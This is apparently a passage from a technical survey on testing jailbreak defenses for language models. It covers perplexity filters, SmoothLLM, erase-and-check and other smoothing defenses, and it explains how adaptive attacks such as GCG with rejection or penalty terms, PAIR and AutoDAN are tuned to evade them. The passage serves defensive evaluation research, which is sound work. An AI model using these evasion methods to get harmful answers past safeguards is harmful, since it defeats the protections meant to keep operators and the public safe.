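The prose alone would score about 20 and the suffix alone about 2,980. Because the filter averages over all the tokens, the 80 ordinary ones bring the whole prompt's score down to 55, which is not unusual. The harmless sentence "This film is good" scores 137 under GPT-2, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). An attacker can lower the prompt's score further, to about 25, by putting 480 tokens of prose before the suffix instead of 80.

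A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately and uses the highest score. In the example, a window that covers only the suffix scores 2,980, however much prose surrounds it. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, slide a window of *W* tokens along the prompt one token at a time and compute

$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_{j}\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}\ell_{j+i}\right),$$

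where ℓ is the loss on each token. Earlier windowed filters cut the prompt into fixed chunks, which can split an anomaly. If ten odd tokens fall half in one 10-token chunk and half in the next, each chunk has an average loss of 5.5 and scores only 245. A sliding window avoids this, but its length still matters. Three odd tokens among seven ordinary ones give a 10-token window a score of just 90.

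There is a good theoretical reason why perplexity catches gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for telling uniformly random tokens from text generated by the scoring model. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, every random sequence of length *t* has probability *V*^(−*t*), while the scoring model gives the sequence probability PPL(*x*)^(−*t*). The ratio of the two is

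$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}{V}\right)^{t},$$

so for a given length, perplexity contains everything that a test between these two hypotheses can use. The result holds only for those two hypotheses, though, and an attacker doesn't have to write anything resembling random tokens.

### Setting the threshold

Designers have set the filter's threshold in different ways. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, so that none of those requests triggered the filter without a suffix. This threshold did not take ordinary traffic into account. When they ran everyday instructions through the filter, the whole-prompt version blocked 6.3% and the windowed version 8.9%, averaged over five scoring models. With one of the models, the windowed version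 blocked 16%. They concluded that blocking about one harmless prompt in ten would be "untenable" and that the filter would be more useful as a first stage, with other defenses handling whatever it flagged.

Mura and colleagues instead collected 600 harmless prompts from three public datasets and set the threshold so that 0.5% exceeded it. This controls the false positive rate directly, but 0.5% of 600 is only three prompts, so the threshold depends on the few prompts with the highest perplexity. An operator who wants a rate that low needs a much larger sample, preferably from the service's own traffic.

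Alon and Kamfonas compared GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones and found that some of the ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These ordinary prompts tended to be very short, or to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. By their chosen measure, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, the best single threshold was a perplexity of about 1,000. A single typo can push a short prompt past that threshold. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, changing "good" to "goodd" in the sentence about the film raises its perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

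Windowed filters are also more likely to block long harmless prompts, because each additional window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each window of ordinary prose had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it, the filter would block 0.5% of harmless prompts with ten windows and 22% of those with 500. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real increase is slower, but an evaluator should still compare attacks with harmless prompts of similar length. Otherwise, the filter may seem to detect jailbreaks when it is only detecting long prompts.

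### The first tests, in 2023

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with the standard GCG code, which took 50 hours on one data-center graphics processor. Excluding prompts that still had the algorithm's placeholder suffix, all had a perplexity above 200. To reduce false positives, they trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and prompt length. Length helps because GCG prompts are long, while many harmless prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long.

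On held-out data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. (They write that every miss was a human-written prompt, but their results include four missed GCG prompts.) They counted any prompt meant as an attack, whether or not it worked on any model, so these detection rates can't be converted into an ASR. They ran GCG unchanged and acknowledge that its strings would probably have had lower perplexity if they had told the algorithm to reduce it.

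To test a perplexity filter, Jain and colleagues first ran unmodified GCG with 20-token suffixes against five chat models of six or seven billion parameters. Without a filter, GCG succeeded on up to 96% of requests, depending on the model. Both versions of the filter caught nearly every suffix.

They then assumed an attacker who knows about the filter, and added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimizes:

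$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

Here the first term rewards an affirmative opening, the second rewards probable text, and α sets the balance between them. As they increased α, the suffixes became more fluent, but the ASR fell sharply. At the largest α for which the attack still had any effect, almost every suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the ASR was lower than for the harmful request with no suffix.

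These results looked reassuring because the attack failed even though the attacker had full access and had optimized against the filter. Jain and colleagues note that in image research, one would expect an optimizer to satisfy such a combined objective quickly. They wrote that the defense succeeds "with currently available optimizers" and left open whether better ones would defeat it. This is more cautious than the natural inference that a suffix cannot be both fluent and effective.

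Their own data contain two signs that the optimizer was the problem. An attacker can always leave the suffix off, so if an attack does worse than the bare request, its search has failed and its ASR doesn't measure the filter's strength. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on the randomized detector failed in much the same way, because they had scaled its objective badly.

An experiment with suffix length also suggests that Jain and colleagues were far from the best attack available. At the same α, 10-token suffixes had an average ASR of 52%, compared with 32% for 20-token suffixes, and they passed a 10-token windowed filter 32% of the time rather than 17%. Jain and colleagues don't report how often the same suffix both jailbroke the model and passed the filter. If the two outcomes were independent, the combined rate would be about 17% for the shorter suffixes and 5% for the longer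 ones, so changing one setting would have tripled the attack's success.

Limited computation is another possible explanation. They gave their adaptive attacker 513,000 model evaluations, the same number as Zou and colleagues' original attack, although the adaptive search had to meet two goals instead of one. They defend this kind of limit by arguing that GCG already takes five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models, so a defense that greatly increases the computation needed is worth having. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the attack can't succeed.

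### Building the filter into the search

An evaluator can make an attack account for the filter in two ways. The first, which Jain and colleagues used, is to add the text's improbability to the loss as a penalty. The second is to run the filter on every candidate prompt during the search and discard those that fail.

A penalty works with gradients, so GCG can use it to shortlist replacement tokens before running any candidates. The main difficulty is finding the right weight, which may differ between requests. If the weight is too low, the suffixes fail the filter, and if it's too high, the search produces fluent text that doesn't jailbreak the model. A plain penalty also keeps favoring lower perplexity after the prompt is fluent enough to pass. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 treats scores of 900 and 30 identically, but the penalty makes the jailbreak weaker to get from 900 to 30. The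 penalty has to match the filter as well. Penalizing a suffix's average loss does little to fix a single high-perplexity window, which may be part of why so few of Jain and colleagues' suffixes passed the windowed filter.

Rejection leaves the original objective unchanged. The search discards candidates that fail the filter and picks whichever remaining one makes a compliant answer most likely. The method has no weight to tune and doesn't need gradients, so it also works with attacks that only use text. But it needs a starting prompt that passes, a copy of the filter and a good estimate of the threshold. It can also waste many candidates. GCG's gradient doesn't account for the filter, so most of the tokens it shortlists may be unusable, and the evaluator has to sample more of them to find a few that pass. The search can also get stuck if reaching a better prompt requires changing two tokens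 at once because either change alone would fail the filter.

The amount of computation each check needs depends on the filter. If the filter uses the target model's own probabilities, the evaluator already has them from running the candidate. A separate scoring model requires an extra run per candidate, while a filter based on word counts requires only a table lookup.

Whichever method the evaluator uses, an attack should count as a success only if the same prompt passes the filter and gets a harmful answer. Separate pass and jailbreak rates can both look high even if few prompts do both.

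### The same attacks with and without adaptation

Boreiko and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test of this kind in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They mainly wanted to compare attacks on equal terms, so they proposed a counterpart to the pixel limit in image attacks. The text must be reasonably likely to occur in ordinary writing, and the evaluator also counts the computation the attacker uses.

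They objected to measuring this with a neural language model, because scores from different models aren't comparable and nobody can easily see what produced them. They used an N-gram model instead, which estimates the probability of a token from how often it follows the preceding ones in a large body of text. For pairs of tokens, the basic estimate is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) \approx \frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}.$$

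The paper's filter was built from 1 trillion tokens. When the filter rejects a prompt, an evaluator can look up which token pairs were responsible. The threshold was set to let through 99.9% of natural prompts, a false positive rate of 0.1%. (The paper calls the 99.9% a true positive rate because it treats natural text as the positive class.) The filter makes more mistakes on non-English text.

Unmodified GCG had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 28% across ten models without the filter. The filter reduced this to about 0.9%, based on the figures for the individual models. Boreiko and colleagues print the filtered average as 0.09, or 9%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. They then adapted GCG to reject token replacements that would fail the filter, and its ASR recovered to 24%.

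They did the same with a random-search attack, which changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that make an affirmative opening more likely. Its average ASR was 89% with no filter and 82% after adaptation to the filter. Mura and colleagues tested their sliding-window filter against an unadapted attack of this type, which adds an optimized suffix to a long template. The filter reduced the attack's ASR on Llama 3 8B from 91.2% to zero.

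The filter stops the unadapted attacks, but adapting them restores most of their success. The filter cut GCG's ASR from 28% to 1% when the attack was not adapted to it, and only to 24% when it was. An evaluator who ran only the unadapted version would report that the filter had nearly eliminated the attack. The adapted figure of 24% could also mislead on its own, because it makes the filter look fairly strong even though most GCG attempts fail without it. Any test of a filter therefore needs the undefended ASR too.

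This result is hard to compare directly with that of Jain and colleagues because the filters differed too. Boreiko and colleagues used rejection instead of a penalty, but they also faced a much more permissive filter, with a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of roughly 9%. An N-gram model is also easier to satisfy than a neural one, because it checks only whether neighboring tokens go together, not whether the sentence makes sense. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted an attack to filters based on neural models, the ASR fell from 90% to 62%, and the attack needed more computation. A neural filter can therefore make an adaptive attack harder, but the defense still failed more often than it worked.

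Boreiko and colleagues also examined which token pairs the successful attacks relied on. Many were rare in ordinary text or missing from it, while others were typical of particular sources such as Reddit or computer code. An operator can therefore tighten the filter only so far, because a threshold strict enough to exclude the pairs found in code would also block programmers' legitimate prompts.

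### Attacks that are fluent by design

GCG needs adapting because it can replace any token with any other. Several other attacks produce fairly fluent text without adaptation, either because their objective rewards fluency or because of how they generate candidates.

Two of these attacks are called AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people. It swaps and recombines their sentences and paragraphs, and keeps the versions that make the target more likely to begin its answer affirmatively. Its objective doesn't include perplexity, so its fluency comes from the human-written material. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN (2023) applies the penalty approach one token at a time. It writes a suffix from left to right, and chooses each token both for its effect on the target's answer and for its probability given the preceding text.

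COLD-Attack also uses a penalty. It represents the suffix as continuous values, adjusts them by gradient to satisfy several goals at once, including fluency and an affirmative opening in the model's reply, and converts them into tokens. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* tested four older attacks under a windowed perplexity filter. COLD-Attack, the only one with a fluency term, kept an ASR of 26%, while the other three fell to zero.

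TAP, a successor to PAIR, explores several lines of attack at once and prunes the weak ones. Like PAIR, it doesn't need to optimize perplexity, because a language model writes its prompts. *Papillon* (2024) also uses a language model to write and revise scenarios, and limits their length. Its prompts against GPT-3.5 had an average perplexity of 34.6, well below the average threshold of 58.8. Against Alon and Kamfonas's two-feature classifier, *Papillon*'s ASR fell by less than 10% in nearly all cases.

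LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues' own attack, replaces words in the harmful request with near-synonyms. It accepts a replacement if the target model's internal representation of the prompt moves closer to those of harmless prompts and a second model judges that the meaning hasn't changed. The attack doesn't optimize perplexity either, and Mura and colleagues expect that adding a perplexity penalty would help it further.

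For most of the results below, researchers ran an attack unchanged against a filter. Besides the attacks already described, the table includes DSN, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Don't Say No*. DSN uses GCG's search with an added term that discourages refusal phrases, but it has no term that rewards fluency. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested DSN. PAIR appears twice because *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) also ran it against a filter, with GPT-2 as the scoring model.

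| Attack | Target | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, unadapted | Average of ten models | 28% | About 1% | Boreiko and colleagues |
| GCG, adapted | Average of ten models | 28% | 24% | Boreiko and colleagues |
| Random search, adapted | Average of ten models | 89% | 82% | Boreiko and colleagues |
| DSN | Vicuna | 79.3% | 0.7% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
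| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Vicuna-13B | 89.3% | 0% | Mura and colleagues |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 66.0% | 18.9% | Mura and colleagues |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 57% | *Diagnose Before You Refine* |
| LatentBreak | Vicuna-13B | 74.8% | 66.7% | Mura and colleagues |
| Bare harmful request | Vicuna-13B | 34.0% | 34.0% | Mura and colleagues |

Results are consistent across studies for gibberish prompts but not for PAIR and AutoDAN. Mura and colleagues' filter stopped AutoDAN completely and blocked most of the PAIR prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. PAIR's success rate did not fall in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, and Boreiko and colleagues' N-gram filter reduced both attacks' success only slightly. Mura and colleagues attribute their result to local spikes in perplexity. Both attacks produce long prompts, and a few improbable words are enough to push one window over the threshold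 even though the average stays low.

This is plausible, and it's a fair criticism of tests that report only whole-prompt averages. But prompt length may account for some of the effect. PAIR's prompts were six or seven times as long as the original requests, and AutoDAN's were at least 37 times as long, so the filter had many more windows in which to flag them. LatentBreak mostly lengthened the requests by 6% to 33%. Mura and colleagues don't report the false positive rate on harmless prompts as long as AutoDAN's. AutoDAN's prompts are also derived from a shared set of templates, so one odd phrase in a template could get every prompt derived from it blocked.

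None of these attackers tried to get past the filter. A PAIR user who knew about it could score each prompt before sending it and ask the helper model to rewrite any that failed, which is rejection at the level of whole prompts. PAIR's 18.9% on Vicuna is therefore the ASR of an attacker who doesn't adapt to the filter. It is lower than the 34% for simply typing the harmful request. Because those bare requests still worked about a third of the time, AutoDAN's zero doesn't mean that the filter made Vicuna safe. A table of attack results should always include a row for bare requests.

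### Newer models

Most of these experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024. On later models, gibberish suffixes often fail even when there is no filter. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a single try with GCG succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna and 98.3% of those to GPT-3.5, but on 12.7% of those to GPT-4o and 1.3% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. In Mura and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, GCG had an ASR of zero. LatentBreak reached 10.7% on that model without the filter and 9.4% with it.

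*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a fluent attack on three models trained to reason at length before answering. The attack succeeded 98%, 96% and 98% of the time, and adding a perplexity filter didn't change any of these rates. This fits with the results of Pratap and colleagues, who detected none of the fluent jailbreaks in 3,000 records.

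*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows which attacks still work on frontier models, though it didn't test a perplexity filter. The most successful method, a tree search that revises its prompts based on the model's replies, worked in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model. Fixed templates did worst. Tree search, iterative refinement and persuasion together produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8. If these attacks produce prose as fluent as PAIR's, a perplexity filter in front of such a model would mainly block an attack that no longer works.

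In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) track entropy as an alternative to perplexity. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it. Their detector takes the system prompt as a baseline and keeps a running total of how far the entropy of the user's text exceeds it, so it can respond to a modest rise that lasts for many tokens. They tested it on 1,012 suffix attacks from five methods, including GCG and AutoDAN, and on 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity, which is a much harder test than telling gibberish from clean prose.

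The detector had a better balance of catches and false alarms than the best windowed perplexity filter on all six open models, with an AUROC of 88% on Llama-2-7B. It also located suffixes more accurately, with 79.6% of its alarms falling inside one, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. However, all five attack methods are older than the detector, and none was designed to keep entropy low. An adaptive test would use the detector's running total in the attack's search to penalize or reject candidates.

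## Test defenses that randomly edit or erase parts of the prompt

A perplexity filter catches an attack only if its text looks unusual. The defenses in this section instead rely on random edits to break the attack or on deleting some tokens to expose the harmful request. Several come with a certificate, a proof that the defense holds against every attack that meets stated conditions. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for attacks that don't meet those conditions.

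### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, noticed that GCG suffixes usually stop working after a few random typos. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random *q*% of the characters in each copy. The edits can land anywhere, because the defense doesn't know where a suffix starts or whether there is one.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
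4. Have a judge label each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those; otherwise return one of the others. A tie counts as defended.

Without the defense, fixed GCG attacks succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when the defense used scattered character replacements and more than six copies of the prompt. The defense was less effective against fixed PAIR attacks, reducing the ASR from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

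The defense multiplies the number of answers the model has to generate and makes them less accurate. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters edited, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% under the mildest kind of edit.

To recover that accuracy, Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, this removes the protection, because when typos break a GCG suffix, the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact. They report ASRs of 0% to 2% against GCG, which this rule could not produce, so they may have implemented something else or scored the vote instead of the final answer. Evaluators should always judge the answer the user would receive.

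### What the SmoothLLM theorem assumes

Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when *k* or more of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α be the probability that the edits to one copy break the attack. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote stops the attack is

$$\sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

where *j* is the number of copies on which the attack fails.

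With ten copies, the defense succeeds if the edits break the attack in at least five. This happens about 99% of the time if α is 0.8, 62% if α is 0.5, and 3% if α is 0.2. The result for 0.5 is above 50% only because a tie counts as a success for the defense. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it weakens the defense when α is below one half. At α = 0.2, for example, a single edited copy would stop 20% of attacks, compared with 3% for the vote.

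The value of α depends on *k*, and *k* depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues' average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At *q* = 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, about nine of which land in the suffix. Their printed formula for α contains a counting error, using the number of edits where it needs the length of the suffix. With that corrected, ten copies give:

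| Changed characters needed to break the attack (*k*) | α for one copy | Attacks stopped by ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.62 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 39% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

An attacker who finds a suffix that survives nine typos instead of seven therefore cuts the defense's success from 99% to 39%. Standard GCG doesn't search for such a suffix, because its loss doesn't penalize fragility. The theorem is correct for a given *k*, but an operator can't use it to predict what *k* the next attacker will achieve. For a role-play prompt, α is near zero, as Pratap and colleagues predicted.

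Taken strictly, the definition hardly ever applies, because it covers every string that differs from the suffix in *k* or more places, including other working suffixes of the same length. It also describes changes to the suffix alone, whereas SmoothLLM puts typos in the request too.

The formula also covers only one submission. SmoothLLM makes new random edits each time, so an attacker can resubmit the same prompt until a set of edits fails to stop the attack. At α = 0.8, each attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, but 100 attempts have a 47% chance of at least one success. An evaluation should therefore report the ASR for the number of attempts the operator allows.

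### An adaptive test on a stand-in

Robey and colleagues also tried to attack SmoothLLM adaptively. They argue that GCG can't attack it directly, because GCG needs gradients and the defense's random choices and vote are not differentiable. They considered optimizing the suffix's average performance over edited copies, but gave up because an edit can change the number of tokens. The gradients for different copies then have different sizes, and the attacker can't simply add them.

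They instead built a differentiable stand-in that replaces random tokens, which keeps the prompt length fixed. They optimized suffixes against it and tested them on SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the stand-in edits the prompt differently. A typo can split one familiar token into several strange ones, so a suffix that still works when tokens are replaced may fail when typos are added. The stand-in also leaves the harmful request intact, so the suffixes were never optimized to work with a garbled one. Robey and colleagues report the suffixes' ASR on SmoothLLM but not on the stand-in, so a reader can't tell whether the search failed on the stand-in or found suffixes that worked there but didn't transfer. An evaluator who uses a stand-in should report both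 rates.

The more direct objective is average success over the edits that the defense really makes. In the notation of the GCG loss, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim \mathbb{P}_q(x,s)}\big[-\log p(y^{\star}\mid Q)\big],$$

where *Q* is a randomly edited copy of the request and suffix together. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 to defeat random resizing of images. Mismatched gradients make this objective less convenient to optimize, but they don't rule it out. GCG needs gradients only for its shortlist, and random search doesn't need them at all. Either attack can estimate the average by running each candidate on several edited copies.

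Robey and colleagues put GCG at about 90 minutes per suffix on one data-center processor. Testing every candidate on ten randomly edited copies would raise that to roughly 15 hours. By the standard that Nasr and colleagues apply, that is still far too little computation to count as security in itself. The attacker also doesn't need a suffix that survives every edit. A suffix that survives 60% of edits would win a majority vote over ten copies 63% of the time. The evaluator should measure the final ASR on new random edits, since the search may have found a suffix that works only on the edits it sampled.

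### A newer certificate for SmoothLLM

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, concede that strict *k*-instability "rarely holds in practice". They ran GCG and PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and changed more and more characters in the attacks. The ASR didn't drop to zero at some value of *k*. It declined gradually toward a floor above zero, roughly following

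$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx a e^{-bk} + c.$$

Their replacement condition has two parameters. A suffix is (*k*, ε)-unstable if, once random edits have changed at least *k* of its characters, the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε. Because this averages over random edits, other working suffixes no longer violate it. It gives the bound

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ edits land in the suffix}],$$

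which then goes into the same voting formula as before.

In their worked example, GCG's fitted ASR on Llama 2 falls to 5% after about 5.5 edits, so they set *k* = 6 and ε = 0.05. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% edits, α is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies to guarantee a 95% defense rate, but by their formula two copies would stop 99.5% of attacks and ten would stop 99.998%.

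Those rates are too good to believe because the estimate of ε uses the ASR across many suffixes, while the condition concerns a single suffix. Suppose that six edits always break 95% of suffixes and never break the other 5%. The average ASR after six edits is 5%, as in the example, but the vote stops only 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. An attacker would also choose suffixes from the 5% that survive. Real suffixes probably fall between this extreme and the formula's assumption that all are equally fragile.

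The average also appears to include attacks that never worked. The fitted curve starts at an ASR of about 31% with no edits, so more than two-thirds of the suffixes would have failed without the defense. An ASR of 5% after editing therefore means that about one in six of the working suffixes still worked.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and that an operator must refit the curve for each model and attack. PAIR's ASR falls more slowly than GCG's and has a higher floor. If that floor is above the ε an operator can accept, no number of edits is enough. Their method can help an operator tune SmoothLLM against known attacks, but it doesn't certify the defense against a suffix optimized to work despite typos.

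### Erase-and-check

The erase-and-check procedure in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumptions about fragility. To defend against suffixes, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt.

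The proof takes two sentences. If an attacker appends at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the defense must block the attack. For a set of harmful requests *P* and any suffix *s* of at most *d* tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[\text{filter}(P)].$$

This holds however the attacker found the suffix, even with full access to the filter and unlimited computing power. Computing the certified rate doesn't require running an attack, because it is the filter's detection rate on harmful requests with no suffix added. Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier.

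The theorem applies only if the request stays unchanged, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it. The certified rate is also an average over requests that Kumar and colleagues picked, whereas an attacker can choose one of the 8% that the Llama 2 filter misses. They tested DistilBERT on only 120 requests, after training it on 400 others from the same list. Robey and colleagues point out that 24 of the list's 520 requests ask for nearly the same bomb-making instructions, so the test set probably contained near-copies of training examples.

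An attacker can also append more than *d* tokens. The proof no longer applies, but the defense may still work, because a mostly erased suffix may not get the prompt past the filter. Raising *d* for suffixes adds only one check per token. But if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the defense has to try erasing every subset of up to *d* tokens. Handling up to 20 added tokens in a 36-token prompt takes over 50 billion checks. Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to handle six scattered tokens.

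The certificate is strong because a single flag is enough to block a prompt. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most *d*/2 tokens. But every extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues report false positive rates of only 2% to 3% for suffix defense, but they tested it on short questions written by ChatGPT. The rate seems to be much higher for ordinary instructions. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found that erase-and-check cut Vicuna's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 38.1% to 19.3%. If the defense doesn't change the prompts it allows, it blocked about half of the instructions that Vicuna would have followed correctly.

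Kumar and colleagues offer three faster versions that skip most of the checks and have no certificate. They tested these by adapting GCG to fool the DistilBERT filter, and 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it. A version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught over 90% of these attacks. That sample includes the bare request only 30% of the time, so most of the catches must have come from partly erased suffixes that no longer fooled the filter. But GCG had optimized only the complete suffix, and an adaptive attack on the faster version would also optimize the suffix to fool the filter when partly erased.

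### Mask-and-restore smoothing

Self-denoised smoothing masks random words, has the model fill the gaps, and runs the model on each restored copy before taking a vote. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues use this method because models handle the damaged text in ordinary smoothing badly. Their certificate covers text classification and guarantees that a label stays the same if an attacker replaces up to a stated share of the words. An earlier version, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), also takes its certification procedure from standard randomized smoothing.

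The proof relies on copies in which the masks hide every word the attacker changed. Those copies are identical to masked copies of the original text, so they produce the same votes whatever the attacker wrote. If these votes alone give one label a majority, the attacker can't change the result.

When one word is changed, the share of copies that hide it equals the masking rate, so the defense has to mask more than half of the words to certify even a single replacement. Ji and colleagues masked between 5% and 30% in their jailbreak experiments, which is too little to certify anything by this argument. More masking wouldn't be enough against a long suffix. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so a 20-token suffix makes up most of the attacked prompt. Even if the defense masked all but one token, that token would come from the suffix 56% of the time.

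Ji and colleagues claim a certificate only for classification, which they tested on movie-review sentiment and news topics. For jailbreaks, they report measured refusal rates. When they replayed PAIR prompts that had already broken an undefended Vicuna, the defended model refused 52% to 86% of them, depending on the masking rate. When they ran PAIR directly against the defended model, it refused 58% to 68%, compared with 28% with no defense. The two tests have different baselines, since the undefended model refused none of the replayed prompts. Running PAIR against the defended model is a better test than replaying old prompts because PAIR can revise its prompts using the defended model's answers. But PAIR is a general-purpose attack and doesn't specifically search for prompts that survive masking.

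### How many votes a certificate needs

An operator who wants to certify a vote also has to account for sampling error. The proof concerns all possible masked copies, but the operator sees only the *N* copies that the defense drew at random, so even a unanimous vote could be due to chance.

Pratap and colleagues calculate the number of copies needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If only half of all possible copies would vote for a given result, the chance that *N* random copies all vote for it is 1/2^*N*. This is 3.1% for five copies and 1.6% for six, so the test needs at least six. A one-sided 5% test needs only five, and is enough if the operator cares only whether more than half of all possible copies would vote for the result.

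The general lower bound after a unanimous vote is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/N}.$$

Six unanimous votes certify only that at least about 54% of all possible copies would vote the same way, and certifying 90% takes 36 unanimous votes. With ten copies, at least nine must agree to certify a majority by the same two-sided test, but SmoothLLM treats a prompt as defended if five do. An operator can therefore run SmoothLLM as designed without certifying the result for most prompts. Even a certified majority applies only to copies of the prompt tested, so a different prompt making the same request could still get past the defense.

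### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin and colleagues' own defense, from 2026, randomly edits characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, summarizing or paraphrasing. The model answers the repaired copies, and the defense takes a vote among the answers. Training a small neural network to pick the repair operation worked better than picking it at random. The version with the network also preserved ordinary performance much better than SmoothLLM did. Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy was 36.7% with this version, 19.8% with SmoothLLM and 38.1% with no defense.

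The promised guarantee is a general result about voting. If each processed copy leads the model to refuse with probability α, the vote stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% defense rate, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula gives a minimum of only about 0.70. They recommend using two copies when speed matters, but the bound then requires a probability above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

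The theorem also doesn't show that α is high enough for any real attack. Lin and colleagues try to address this by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to the number of edits, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum on how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee that α rises at any minimum rate. Their comparison of edit types also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the attack. With 10% edits and ten copies, character edits reduced GCG's ASR from 95% to 3–10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to 72–78%. As with SmoothLLM, the guarantee depends on a quantity the attacker can influence.

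For their adaptive test, Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models. They argue that only black-box attacks, which don't need gradients, can adapt to a defense that isn't differentiable. The table shows their results for the better-performing version, along with results for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

| Target | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adapted | AutoDAN-Turbo, fixed |
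|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 12% | 16% | 31% |

Adapting PAIR hardly changed the results. Every PAIR rate in the paper is an even percentage, which suggests that Lin and colleagues tested 50 requests. If so, the increase from 20% to 22% on Vicuna amounts to one request.

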